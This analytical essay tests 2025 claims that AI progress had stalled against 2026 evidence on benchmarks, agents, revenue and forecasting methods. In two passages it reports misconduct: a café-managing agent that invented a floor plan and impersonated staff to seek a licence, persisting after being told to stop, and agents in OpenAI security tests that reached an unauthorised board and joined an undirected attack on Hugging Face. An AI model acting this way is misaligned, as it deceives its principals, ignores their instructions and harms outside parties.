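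The panel made a different claim from Newport's. It said that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", as quoted by Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. A company may be unable to afford a larger model even though it would be better. Transformer gave this explanation in 2025 for the absence of giant models, and chip prices in 2026 fit it. Wiblin reports that the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, although the world's supply of AI computing was tripling every year.

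Larger models don't always score higher, however. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a leaderboard for long office projects, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was rated 1811 in early December 2026, against 1781 for Claude Fable 5.2. By the Elo formula, Sonnet 5.5 would win about 54% of comparisons. Sonnet has been Anthropic's cheaper line, while Fable descends from Mythos, and Fable 5.2 came out two months after Sonnet 5.5. This suggests that good post-training can make up for a lot of size. It doesn't show that a big pretraining run was wasted, because Anthropic may have enlarged Sonnet too.

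The absence of an even larger model at the end of 2026 is weak evidence of a limit. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published proposals to slow the development of the most advanced models for safety reasons.

The claim that progress had stalled has probably been refuted. Both sides agreed in 2025 that post-training was driving most of that year's gains, and that observation still holds. It is also still unclear how many more times companies can afford to scale up.

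### 3. Gains showed on benchmarks and in contests but not in use

In 2025 Newport and Marcus could fairly say that few companies described the new models as much more useful. By mid-2026 software companies very often described new models that way, Anthropic most of all. According to Anthropic figures cited by Wiblin, Claude wrote 80% of the code the company adopted, each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, and Claude succeeded at about 75% of the hardest open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months before.

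Anthropic sells the tool, and Wiblin finds weaknesses in its evidence. The belief that Claude's code is as good as a person's comes from a staff survey, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Extra code also becomes less valuable as a company gets more of it. Anthropic reported that when its researchers had chosen a wrong direction, Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, the figure was only 20%. AI judged the answers in both cases.

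Gains outside the AI companies are smaller. The AI Index puts them at 14% to 26% in customer support and software development and up to 72% in marketing teams, with weak or negative effects on tasks that need more judgement. These gains in use are real, but smaller than the doubling or tripling of benchmark scores would suggest.

In September 2025 the best models beat professionals about 40% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, as graded by human experts. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but those graders were AI models. He replies that less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human work, so the models must have improved a great deal. That is fair, though part of the change could come from companies now training models to produce what AI graders like. The human experts had often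 disagreed with one another, so a human panel might well have been less one-sided.

Even a perfect score would leave most of the remaining work. By OpenAI's formula, which includes the time a worker spends on review, a model as fast as GPT-5.2 that never failed would still take 146 minutes, compared with 404 by hand. That would save 64% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2. Better answers would save no more time beyond that unless people trusted the model enough to check less.

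Researchers also report that checking AI output is a bottleneck. Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of coding agents a scope and access to papers and tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take months, and have found no major error in what they have checked so far. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output.

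The claim was partly right. The gains did reach people's work, first and most strongly in programming, but they shrank on the way.

### 4. Agents were too unreliable for real work, and would stay so for years

By early 2026, the claim that progress had stalled had proved wrong for programming. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes equations stayed productive for 88 hours.

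Running a business is a harder test, because the instructions are vague and the effects of a bad decision may not show for weeks. Wiblin describes how Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, hired two baristas and manages them over Slack. It also arranged electricity and broadband and applied to the police for permission to put seats outside. It usually orders coffee and food on time, but when it misses the deadline the café has nothing to sell.

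Mona also invented a floor plan for the seating application. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It bought 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, so it must have spent about $26,000.

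The San Francisco shop run by Luna, a version of Claude, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in funds in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handles daily operations fairly well, although it ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and sold the spares as merchandise. It does almost no long-term planning.

The café's losses don't prove much by themselves. Wiblin thinks most new cafés opened by people also fail within a few years, and Andon Labs did not run a second café under a human manager for comparison. The AI manager's behaviour is more informative. It twice impersonated colleagues to get a licence, which would probably get a human manager fired.

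Vending-Bench 2 allows a rough comparison with people, though only in simulation. A model gets $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible. Models finished with about $10,000 by mid-2026, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. The designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. Some recent models earned less because their developers trained them to avoid the cut-throat tactics that work best in the game, so a low score can reflect good behaviour.

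AA-Briefcase comes closest to ordinary office work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects, each lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks in total. Specialists from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months writing them. The models must search nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict one another, and then produce work such as financial models and board presentations. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

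Meeting every requirement is a harsh standard. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one 85% of the time, independently, it would get full marks on about 4% of tasks. The strongest group of models passed only about 55% of the checks that needed just the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. The launch article gives no score for a human professional, who would surely miss some requirements too.

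The models have improved since then. In the December ratings, Sonnet 5.5 was 158 points above Claude Opus 5, released in July, so it would win about 71% of comparisons between them. Such ratings measure which model does better, but not how many tasks either one finishes.

Results in technical work outside programming were mixed. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) reported in May that every frontier model scored below 50% at finding the causes of faults in large computer systems. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* lists a score below 20% for reproducing astrophysics papers. On another test of research papers, it lists 38.8% for the best system and 83.5% for PhD-level experts.

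Reliability also includes staying within the assigned task. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal security tests, about 1,200 agents gained access to an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face that no human had directed. The agents' coordination was impressive, but the attack is also a good reason not to leave such agents unsupervised.

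Marcus's claim was partly right. Within months, it proved wrong about programming. It has held up so far for loosely defined work, but he predicted that the trouble would last for years, and only one year has passed. Wiblin says the models have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at such work, and that nobody can yet measure whether the gap between their performance on it and on programming is closing.

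### 5. Nobody was fixing hallucination

Companies were working on hallucination, and the late-2025 models made fewer false statements in some settings, especially with web search, but the problem continued in 2026. Mona's floor plan is one example. R&D World describes another, in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it seconds later, and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. The voice model had no timer and made up a time instead of saying so. Altman called this a "known issue" and thought a fix might take another year.

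These are single cases and don't give a rate. The way testers now grade work is better evidence. In late 2026 Artificial Analysis offered a test of legal work with 120 private tasks, built with Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. The test's newer version checks every document against the sources and gives no credit to one that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The companies probably wouldn't have needed that rule if models had stopped inventing things.

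Progress came partly from people getting better at catching false statements. In the Riemann work, most of Claude's 600 ideas led nowhere, but this did no harm because reviewers looked for gaps in the argument and a computer checked the formal proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira likewise had a fresh agent review every result and asked for a proof or computation wherever possible.

This weakens Marcus's argument that nobody could build reliable agents without a principled solution to hallucination. In programming and mathematics, outside checks provided much of the reliability instead. Even in mathematics, a proof checker confirms only that a proof is valid for the formal statement, and a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians think it means. A café owner has no equivalent program to check a floor plan.

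Marcus was right that hallucination has not been fixed, since users still have to check the answers they get, but he was wrong to think that agents would be useless until it was.

### 6. Businesses saw little return

Companies selling AI had very strong revenue. Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) at $47 billion in May 2026. He estimates that its gross margin on running the models rose from 38% to over 70% in a year. Zitron had called generative AI a $50 billion market, and within a year Anthropic alone had almost reached that rate. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028 if its recent growth continued, which is a good reason not to extrapolate that growth.

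Profits remain in doubt, so Zitron's worry about investors still holds up, even though his estimate of the market did not. According to Világgazdaság, a Hungarian business newspaper, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on serving paying use. The rest went on training, research, free users and other costs. The newspaper also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI could burn through $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, on expected revenue of $35 billion.

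The stall claim, however, was about AI's customers, and the evidence on them has barely changed. McKinsey's annual survey, published in August 2026, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as the year before. The AI Index found that the use of agents was still in single-digit percentages in nearly every business department. Both findings on agents can be true, since a large company can expand its use of agents in one department and use none in the others.

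A flat 37% does not prove that nothing changed, because the survey records only whether there was any effect. A company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 5% counts the same in both years. Still, the models improved greatly between the two surveys, and wider use of them should have led at least some more companies to report an effect. The AI100 panel came to a similar view in November, writing that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effect shows in neither economic statistics nor companies' returns.

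One would expect the returns from AI to appear first in software, and a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang suggests why they haven't. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code was only one limit on how much software people produced. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it, test it and persuade people to use it. A company that pays for agents and gets three times the code, but little more that customers want, spends more while earning about the same.

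Wiblin argues that people would not spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless, and he thinks the old claim that AI is a toy no longer holds. He is right about that, but the spending is a cost to customers, who can spend on convenience or experiments as well as to make a profit.

The claim about AI's effect on company profits has held up so far, but it was never good evidence that the technology had stalled. This became much clearer in 2026, when models improved rapidly while the share of companies reporting a profit effect stayed the same.

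### 7. Language models would not reach human-level generality without new ideas

Patel and Sutton had argued that language models cannot learn on the job. As of July 2026, Wiblin knew of no progress on this. The companies had improved their agents without solving it.

AA-Briefcase gives some idea of how much the missing ability matters. Its projects run for weeks, but a model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work. An employee in week five would remember weeks one to four, while the model has to reconstruct the situation from the files. Models succeed less often on tasks that need more files. The setup roughly matches Patel's description, in which a user can only give a model more notes to read. In many jobs, though, a model that read notes better might not need to learn.

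The mathematical results are the best evidence against the stall claims. Marcus and Sutton did not expect language models to get far beyond what people had already written, but in 2026 the models produced new results on questions experts had been unable to answer. Wiblin examined a May result in which an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. The model listed possible approaches and worked through them until one succeeded, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin was impressed but barely changed his forecast, because mathematics gives models clear feedback that most jobs lack. He would give more weight to a sudden insight that reframed a whole problem.

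The models' abilities remained uneven. The best model in the AI Index read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In February 2026 the company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Forty-two said to walk, overlooking that the car has to be there too. That count comes from a single run of each model, and some people thought the question ambiguous. Later models probably no longer have either fault, but users keep finding new ones, as one would expect if the models' skills depend heavily on what they were trained for.

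Forecasts of a slowdown have also become more careful. Bengio and colleagues consider three paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because of shortages of data or energy. It could continue at its recent pace, or it could speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. They say current trends are consistent with continued improvement. Wiblin says that by 2030 AI companies may be buying such a large share of the world's chips and memory that they can no longer expand their computing by taking supply from phones and games.

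He also says that much of the argument would be settled by knowing how much training on checkable tasks like programming improves a model at everything else. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might be enough for human-level generality, but otherwise models will become excellent at programming and remain mediocre at work like management. The companies may know the answer from their own experiments, but they have not published it.

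Marcus and Sutton's claim that language models cannot reach human-level generality without a new method is untested. No language model had reached it by December 2026, but few who disagreed with them had expected one to by then. Another year of better benchmark scores would not be enough to disprove the claim.

### The verdicts

| Stall claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The best models had nearly stopped improving | Refuted | ARC-AGI-2 rose to 92.5%, and models produced new results on open mathematical problems |
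| 2. Larger pretraining runs no longer paid | Probably refuted | Claude Mythos, reportedly about five times the size of Opus, did better than the earlier trend predicted; its size is a rumour |
| 3. Gains showed on benchmarks but not in use | Partly right | Programmers gained a lot, but measured gains elsewhere were mostly much smaller than the rise in scores |
| 4. Agents were too unreliable, and would stay so for years | Partly right | Coding agents work for hours alone; the best model fully completed 3% of AA-Briefcase tasks |
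| 5. Nobody was fixing hallucination | Partly right | Outside checks made agents usable in programming and mathematics, but models still invent facts |
| 6. Businesses saw little return | Upheld so far | 37% of companies reported any profit effect, the same as a year earlier |
| 7. Language models need new ideas to reach human-level generality | Untested | Nobody has shown learning on the job, and no model has reached the level in question |

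## What one launch can show about the trend

In 2025 people often judged the pace of AI progress from a single launch. Many concluded from GPT-5 in August that progress had slowed, and some concluded from Gemini 3 in November that it hadn't. The two launches brought almost the same gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Given the error in the scores, neither launch was enough to show whether the pace had changed.

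### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on the same scale

The table uses the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. The yearly rate is the gain over the row above, scaled up from the time between the two releases to a full year.

| Model | Release in 2025 | ECI | 90% interval | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 | none given | 2.9 | 9.5 |
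| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 | 2.0 | 32 |

The public treated GPT-5 as a flop, and a Google executive presented Gemini 3 as proof that there were "no walls in sight". The two models' yearly rates differ by about one point. Both are below 14 points a year, Epoch's average for record-setting models since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The 32 points a year in the last row is unreliable because GPT-5.2 Pro came out only 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and scaling up from such a short time magnifies any error.

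The error in a single model's score is large. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro extends about 2 points either side of its score, which is about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch gives GPT-5 a score of exactly 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130, both without intervals, which suggests that it uses these two models to fix the scale. If so, GPT-5's score adds no error to the comparison, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over it was between 1.3 and 5.1 points, a rate of 5 to 18 points a year. The same calculation for GPT-5's lead over o3 gives 5 to 15 points a year.

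Epoch estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models. Each of the two launches is therefore consistent with both the recent pace of 14 points a year and a return to the old pace of 6. Two launches three months apart aren't enough to distinguish a slowdown from a continuation of the trend.

The errors may also be correlated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimated the ability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. If the method overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, it also overestimates the ability of every model that did well on it. Some of that error cancels in the difference between two models if they were tested on the same benchmarks, but not if they were tested on different ones.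 The two intervals therefore can't simply be combined as if their errors were independent.

A longer period gives a more precise estimate of the pace because the same error is spread over more time. From o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the index rose 8 points in eight months, or about 12 a year, give or take about 4 if the errors in the two scores are independent. That rules out a complete stop, but only just rules out a halving of the pace.

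GPT-5's rate looks slow partly because the baseline is o3, which was 1.3 points above Epoch's trend line. GPT-5 itself was within a tenth of a point of the line. Gemini 3 Pro was a point below the line, although it was better received than GPT-5.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

Epoch draws a band about six points wide around its trend line. The band should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. If the rate of progress had halved after GPT-5, to 7 points a year, a new record-setting model would still have fallen inside the band until about 18 December, more than four months after GPT-5. Detecting the slowdown in 2025 would have taken even longer, because Epoch calculated this band with results up to June 2026, and a band based on fewer models would have been wider.

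Quiet periods are misleading too. On 17 November 2025 the best score was 150.3, from GPT-5 Pro. That was 0.3 points more than GPT-5 had scored in August, a rate of one point a year. GPT-5.1, which had just come out, scored 149.6. On these figures, progress would have appeared to have stalled until Gemini 3 Pro came out the next day.

After its release in March 2023, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and no later model has led for as long. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 by 0.3 points. That year of almost no gain is a far better case for a stall than the three months after GPT-5. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the start of a 90% acceleration in April 2024, two months after Claude 3 Opus took the lead.

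Epoch also re-estimates the scores of models that have not changed. In that earlier edition, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That score puts its gain over GPT-5 at 14 points a year, exactly the average pace, instead of 11. One possible reason for the revision is a bias that Ho and colleagues describe, in which new benchmarks look harder than they are because few models have done well on them yet. This would inflate the newest models' scores until more results came in.

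Ho and colleagues tested how well such data reveal a change of pace. They simulated models and benchmarks and checked whether their method could detect when progress doubled in speed. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it as a warning that something deserves a closer look. They did not test it on slowdowns, but a method that mistakes noise for an acceleration would probably mistake it for a slowdown too.

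The index also misses some kinds of progress. Claude Opus 4.5, which changed more programmers' minds than any other model, scored 149.97, slightly below GPT-5, so by this measure its launch added nothing. A likely reason, given by Ho and colleagues, is that a single number can't describe models with different strengths. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. On METR's time horizon measure, Opus 4.5 was well ahead of GPT-5.

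### The model chosen for comparison

Ho and colleagues use different units from the ECI. On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 a year, and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The table shows how GPT-5's gain depends on the model it is compared with.

| GPT-5 compared with | Gain | Months of average progress | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.05 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.56 | 12 | 5 |
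| o3 | 0.14 | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 0.14 | 3 | 1 |

Marcus compared GPT-5 with the month-old Grok 4 and found it barely better. The gain was small, but it amounted to three months of average progress in one month. That comparison makes progress look faster than it was, because Grok 4 had only matched o3, which was already three months old. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 exaggerates progress even more, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and scored lower than the earlier o1. The fairest comparison is with o3, the best earlier model. GPT-5 improved on it by three months of average progress in a little under four months.

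People who said that GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3 were comparing across much longer periods. Epoch's September table starts in 2023, so it leaves out GPT-3. The nearest model in it is a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which scored 113, against 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore gained about 24 points on GPT-4, while GPT-4 gained about 13 on GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-3, GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 was larger than 13 points, but the table doesn't show by how much. It does show that GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4, which users who had seen every release in between could easily forget.

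### The scoring rule

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Ajay Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) turned 238 business school case studies, each about a decision a company had to make, into a test of 615 questions. For each question they made a checklist from the instructor's solution, and an AI model marked the answers against it. They checked a sample of the marking against human graders.

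They then scored the same answers in two ways. One gives partial credit for the share of the checklist an answer covers, and the other counts only answers that cover all of it. The test included four OpenAI models released over about two years.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 63.9% | 87.2% | 23.3 points |
| Complete answers only | 13.2% | 47.6% | 34.4 points |

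Someone could truthfully report that the score rose by about a third, that the models missed about two-thirds fewer checklist points, or that they gave complete answers 3.6 times as often. The scoring rules give different results because a complete answer must get every element right. If a checklist had five independent elements, raising the success rate on each from 64% to 87% would raise the share of complete answers from 11% to 50%. The same arithmetic made long programming jobs so sensitive to small gains in reliability.

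Most of the gain came early. GPT-4.1 had already reached 80.7% with partial credit and GPT-5 84.9%. In the seven months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the score rose by only 2.3 points with partial credit and 1.1 points for complete answers. The ECI rose by 6.5 points between the same two models, a little below its usual pace. Patel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to scores approaching the maximum. That may be right for partial credit, but more than half of the answers were still incomplete, so the stricter score could still have risen a lot. Some checklists may include items that no reasonable student would think of, in which case the highest achievable score is well below 100%.

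A later result also supports the view that recent gains were concentrated in technical work. Claude Fable 5 is about ten points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the ECI, or roughly nine months of progress, but on the business cases it scored 88.0% with partial credit, against 88.4% for Sonnet. A sceptic judging by the business cases alone would have decent evidence that progress nearly stopped after GPT-5. However, they are only one benchmark, with single questions and AI marking.

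### A jump that did not last

Commentators can make the opposite mistake of taking a good launch for an acceleration. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, and their scores had risen steadily for two years. Then, in early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview brought about six months of progress in three, according to Wiblin. If that pace had continued, the AI advances forecasters expected would have arrived in half the time.

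Mythos's successor came two months later, and its gain was back at the old rate. Anthropic's researchers had been using Mythos in their work during that time, so if AI was already greatly speeding up AI research, some of the effect should have shown. Wiblin warns that this is only two data points. Epoch's index gives some independent support, because Claude Fable 5, the public version of the successor, was only half a point above the trend line when it came out in June.

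Wiblin attributes the jump to Mythos's size. Anthropic may have trained such a large model sooner than past growth would have suggested. He expects every company to do this every year or two, with a jump each time and progress at the ordinary pace in between.

If he is right, launches between two big training runs will tend to look disappointing, and a launch that follows a big run will look like a breakthrough. A fair measure of the pace would compare one big run with the next. GPT-5 was a launch between big runs, since Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

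### The software around the model

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and got two scores on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that uses features OpenAI designed for managing long sessions.

The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference comes from the set-up. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2, which people took as a great advance in reasoning. The lower score is the one to compare with other companies' models. The higher score shows what Astra can do with software that suits it, which matters to customers who have that software. A chart that showed older models with the standard software and Astra with OpenAI's features would overstate the improvement by 37 points.

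Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove this problem. When a model had results from several set-ups, Ho and colleagues used the best one. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it favours models that people have tested many times.

### Do METR's data show a slowdown?

A more careful version of the stall argument uses METR's time horizons. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons, which models their growth as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and later levels off. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, is 6 June 2025, two months before GPT-5.

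Their curve fits METR's data much better by their measure, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured the error in minutes, whereas METR used logarithms. In minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes counts for more than an estimate for GPT-4 that is four times too high, so the newest models largely determine the shape of the curve. Only three of the fifteen models, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Codex-Max, came out after the supposed inflection point.

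Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that the comparison of errors isn't fair, that their more elaborate models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to. They call continued exponential growth plausible and want only to show that forecasts of it are fragile. They have a point, since a curve that eventually bends can look nearly the same as an exponential until after the bend.

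Later results can test the simple curve because a sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The curve passes close to GPT-5's 138-minute horizon two months after its inflection point, so its ceiling can't be much more than four and a half hours. METR published a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Ge and colleagues' data end with Codex-Max, which was released five days before Opus 4.5.

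METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was too wide for that result to refute the curve on its own. The 2026 results are much further above the ceiling. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, or 9 if short tasks are counted differently, and Mythos Preview at 16 or more. Switching to METR's new set of tasks had raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion only takes it to about seven hours, so the simple sigmoid's forecast for 2026 was still too low.

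The second model in the same paper is harder to test. It treats a horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. Ge and colleagues prove that if several such technologies arrive one after another, the overall curve keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. So a long exponential record may just reflect breakthroughs that happened to arrive in time, and extending the trend assumes that another will arrive.

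They estimate that base abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. But their forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, so earlier results can't show which is right. METR's tasks are also too short to measure the newest models reliably. Epoch's index was still on its straight-line trend in June, and GPT-6 Astra's scores in September show no plateau, although some come from tests on which it scored near the maximum. The November 2024 date looks doubtful if Mythos owed its jump to a larger pretraining run. Otherwise this version of the argument remains open.

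The ICML machine-learning conference accepted the paper in 2026 with a firmer subtitle, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticizes the popular version of the argument, that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". The slogan is true, as the course of any epidemic shows, but it doesn't help predict when the curve will bend. Anyone could have said the same in 2020 or 2023.

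It is also unclear what "exponential" means here. The ECI rises in a straight line while METR's time horizons curve upwards, and the essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a different vertical scale. Ho and colleagues' results support this. They found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its score on their scale. Equal gains in C therefore multiply the horizon by equal factors, and the factor for a normal year's gain of 0.55 is about 7.6. Someone who says that progress is linear and someone who says that it is exponential may agree on every fact, and they can only usefully disagree about whether the pace has changed on a particular scale.

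The best way to choose between curves is to test how well each predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* does this for four measures and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the ECI and METR's time horizons. The horizons also depend on a statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) presents an alternative to METR's method that is better than METR's baseline at predicting which tasks an AI model will complete.

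### Checks for the next launch

The most useful check on a launch is a forecast written down beforehand, which anyone can compare with the new model. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, recorded her predictions for 2026 and the figures behind them. The best ECI score was 154 at the time and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169. She predicted 24 hours for METR's longest time horizon, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15. Memories of what one expected can shift, as Karpathy's did about the 2025 coding agents, and a written forecast keeps the forecaster from quietly changing hers.

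A good forecast of the trend can still miss a single launch badly. Cotra overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark but far underestimated revenue. She expected the leading companies' annualized revenue to grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. The only benchmark she underestimated was FrontierMath. OpenAI announced o3 a week after she registered her forecast, and the best score rose from about 2% to about 24%.

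The cases above support some further checks:

- Compare the new model with the best earlier one, and divide the gain by the time between them.
- Convert the margin of error into weeks of progress. If it covers half the time since the last record, the launch can't show a change of pace.
- Use a broad index as well as a test of the work that matters to you. In Ho and colleagues' tests, the combined score predicted METR's horizons well, while SWE-bench Verified, the score that companies advertised most in November 2025, did worse than simply guessing the average.
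- Make sure that both models ran with the same software and that testers marked them by the same rule.
- Look at more than one kind of score. A gain that looks small with partial credit may be large for complete answers.
- Wait for at least one more launch before announcing a new trend, and longer if the model was much larger than those before it.
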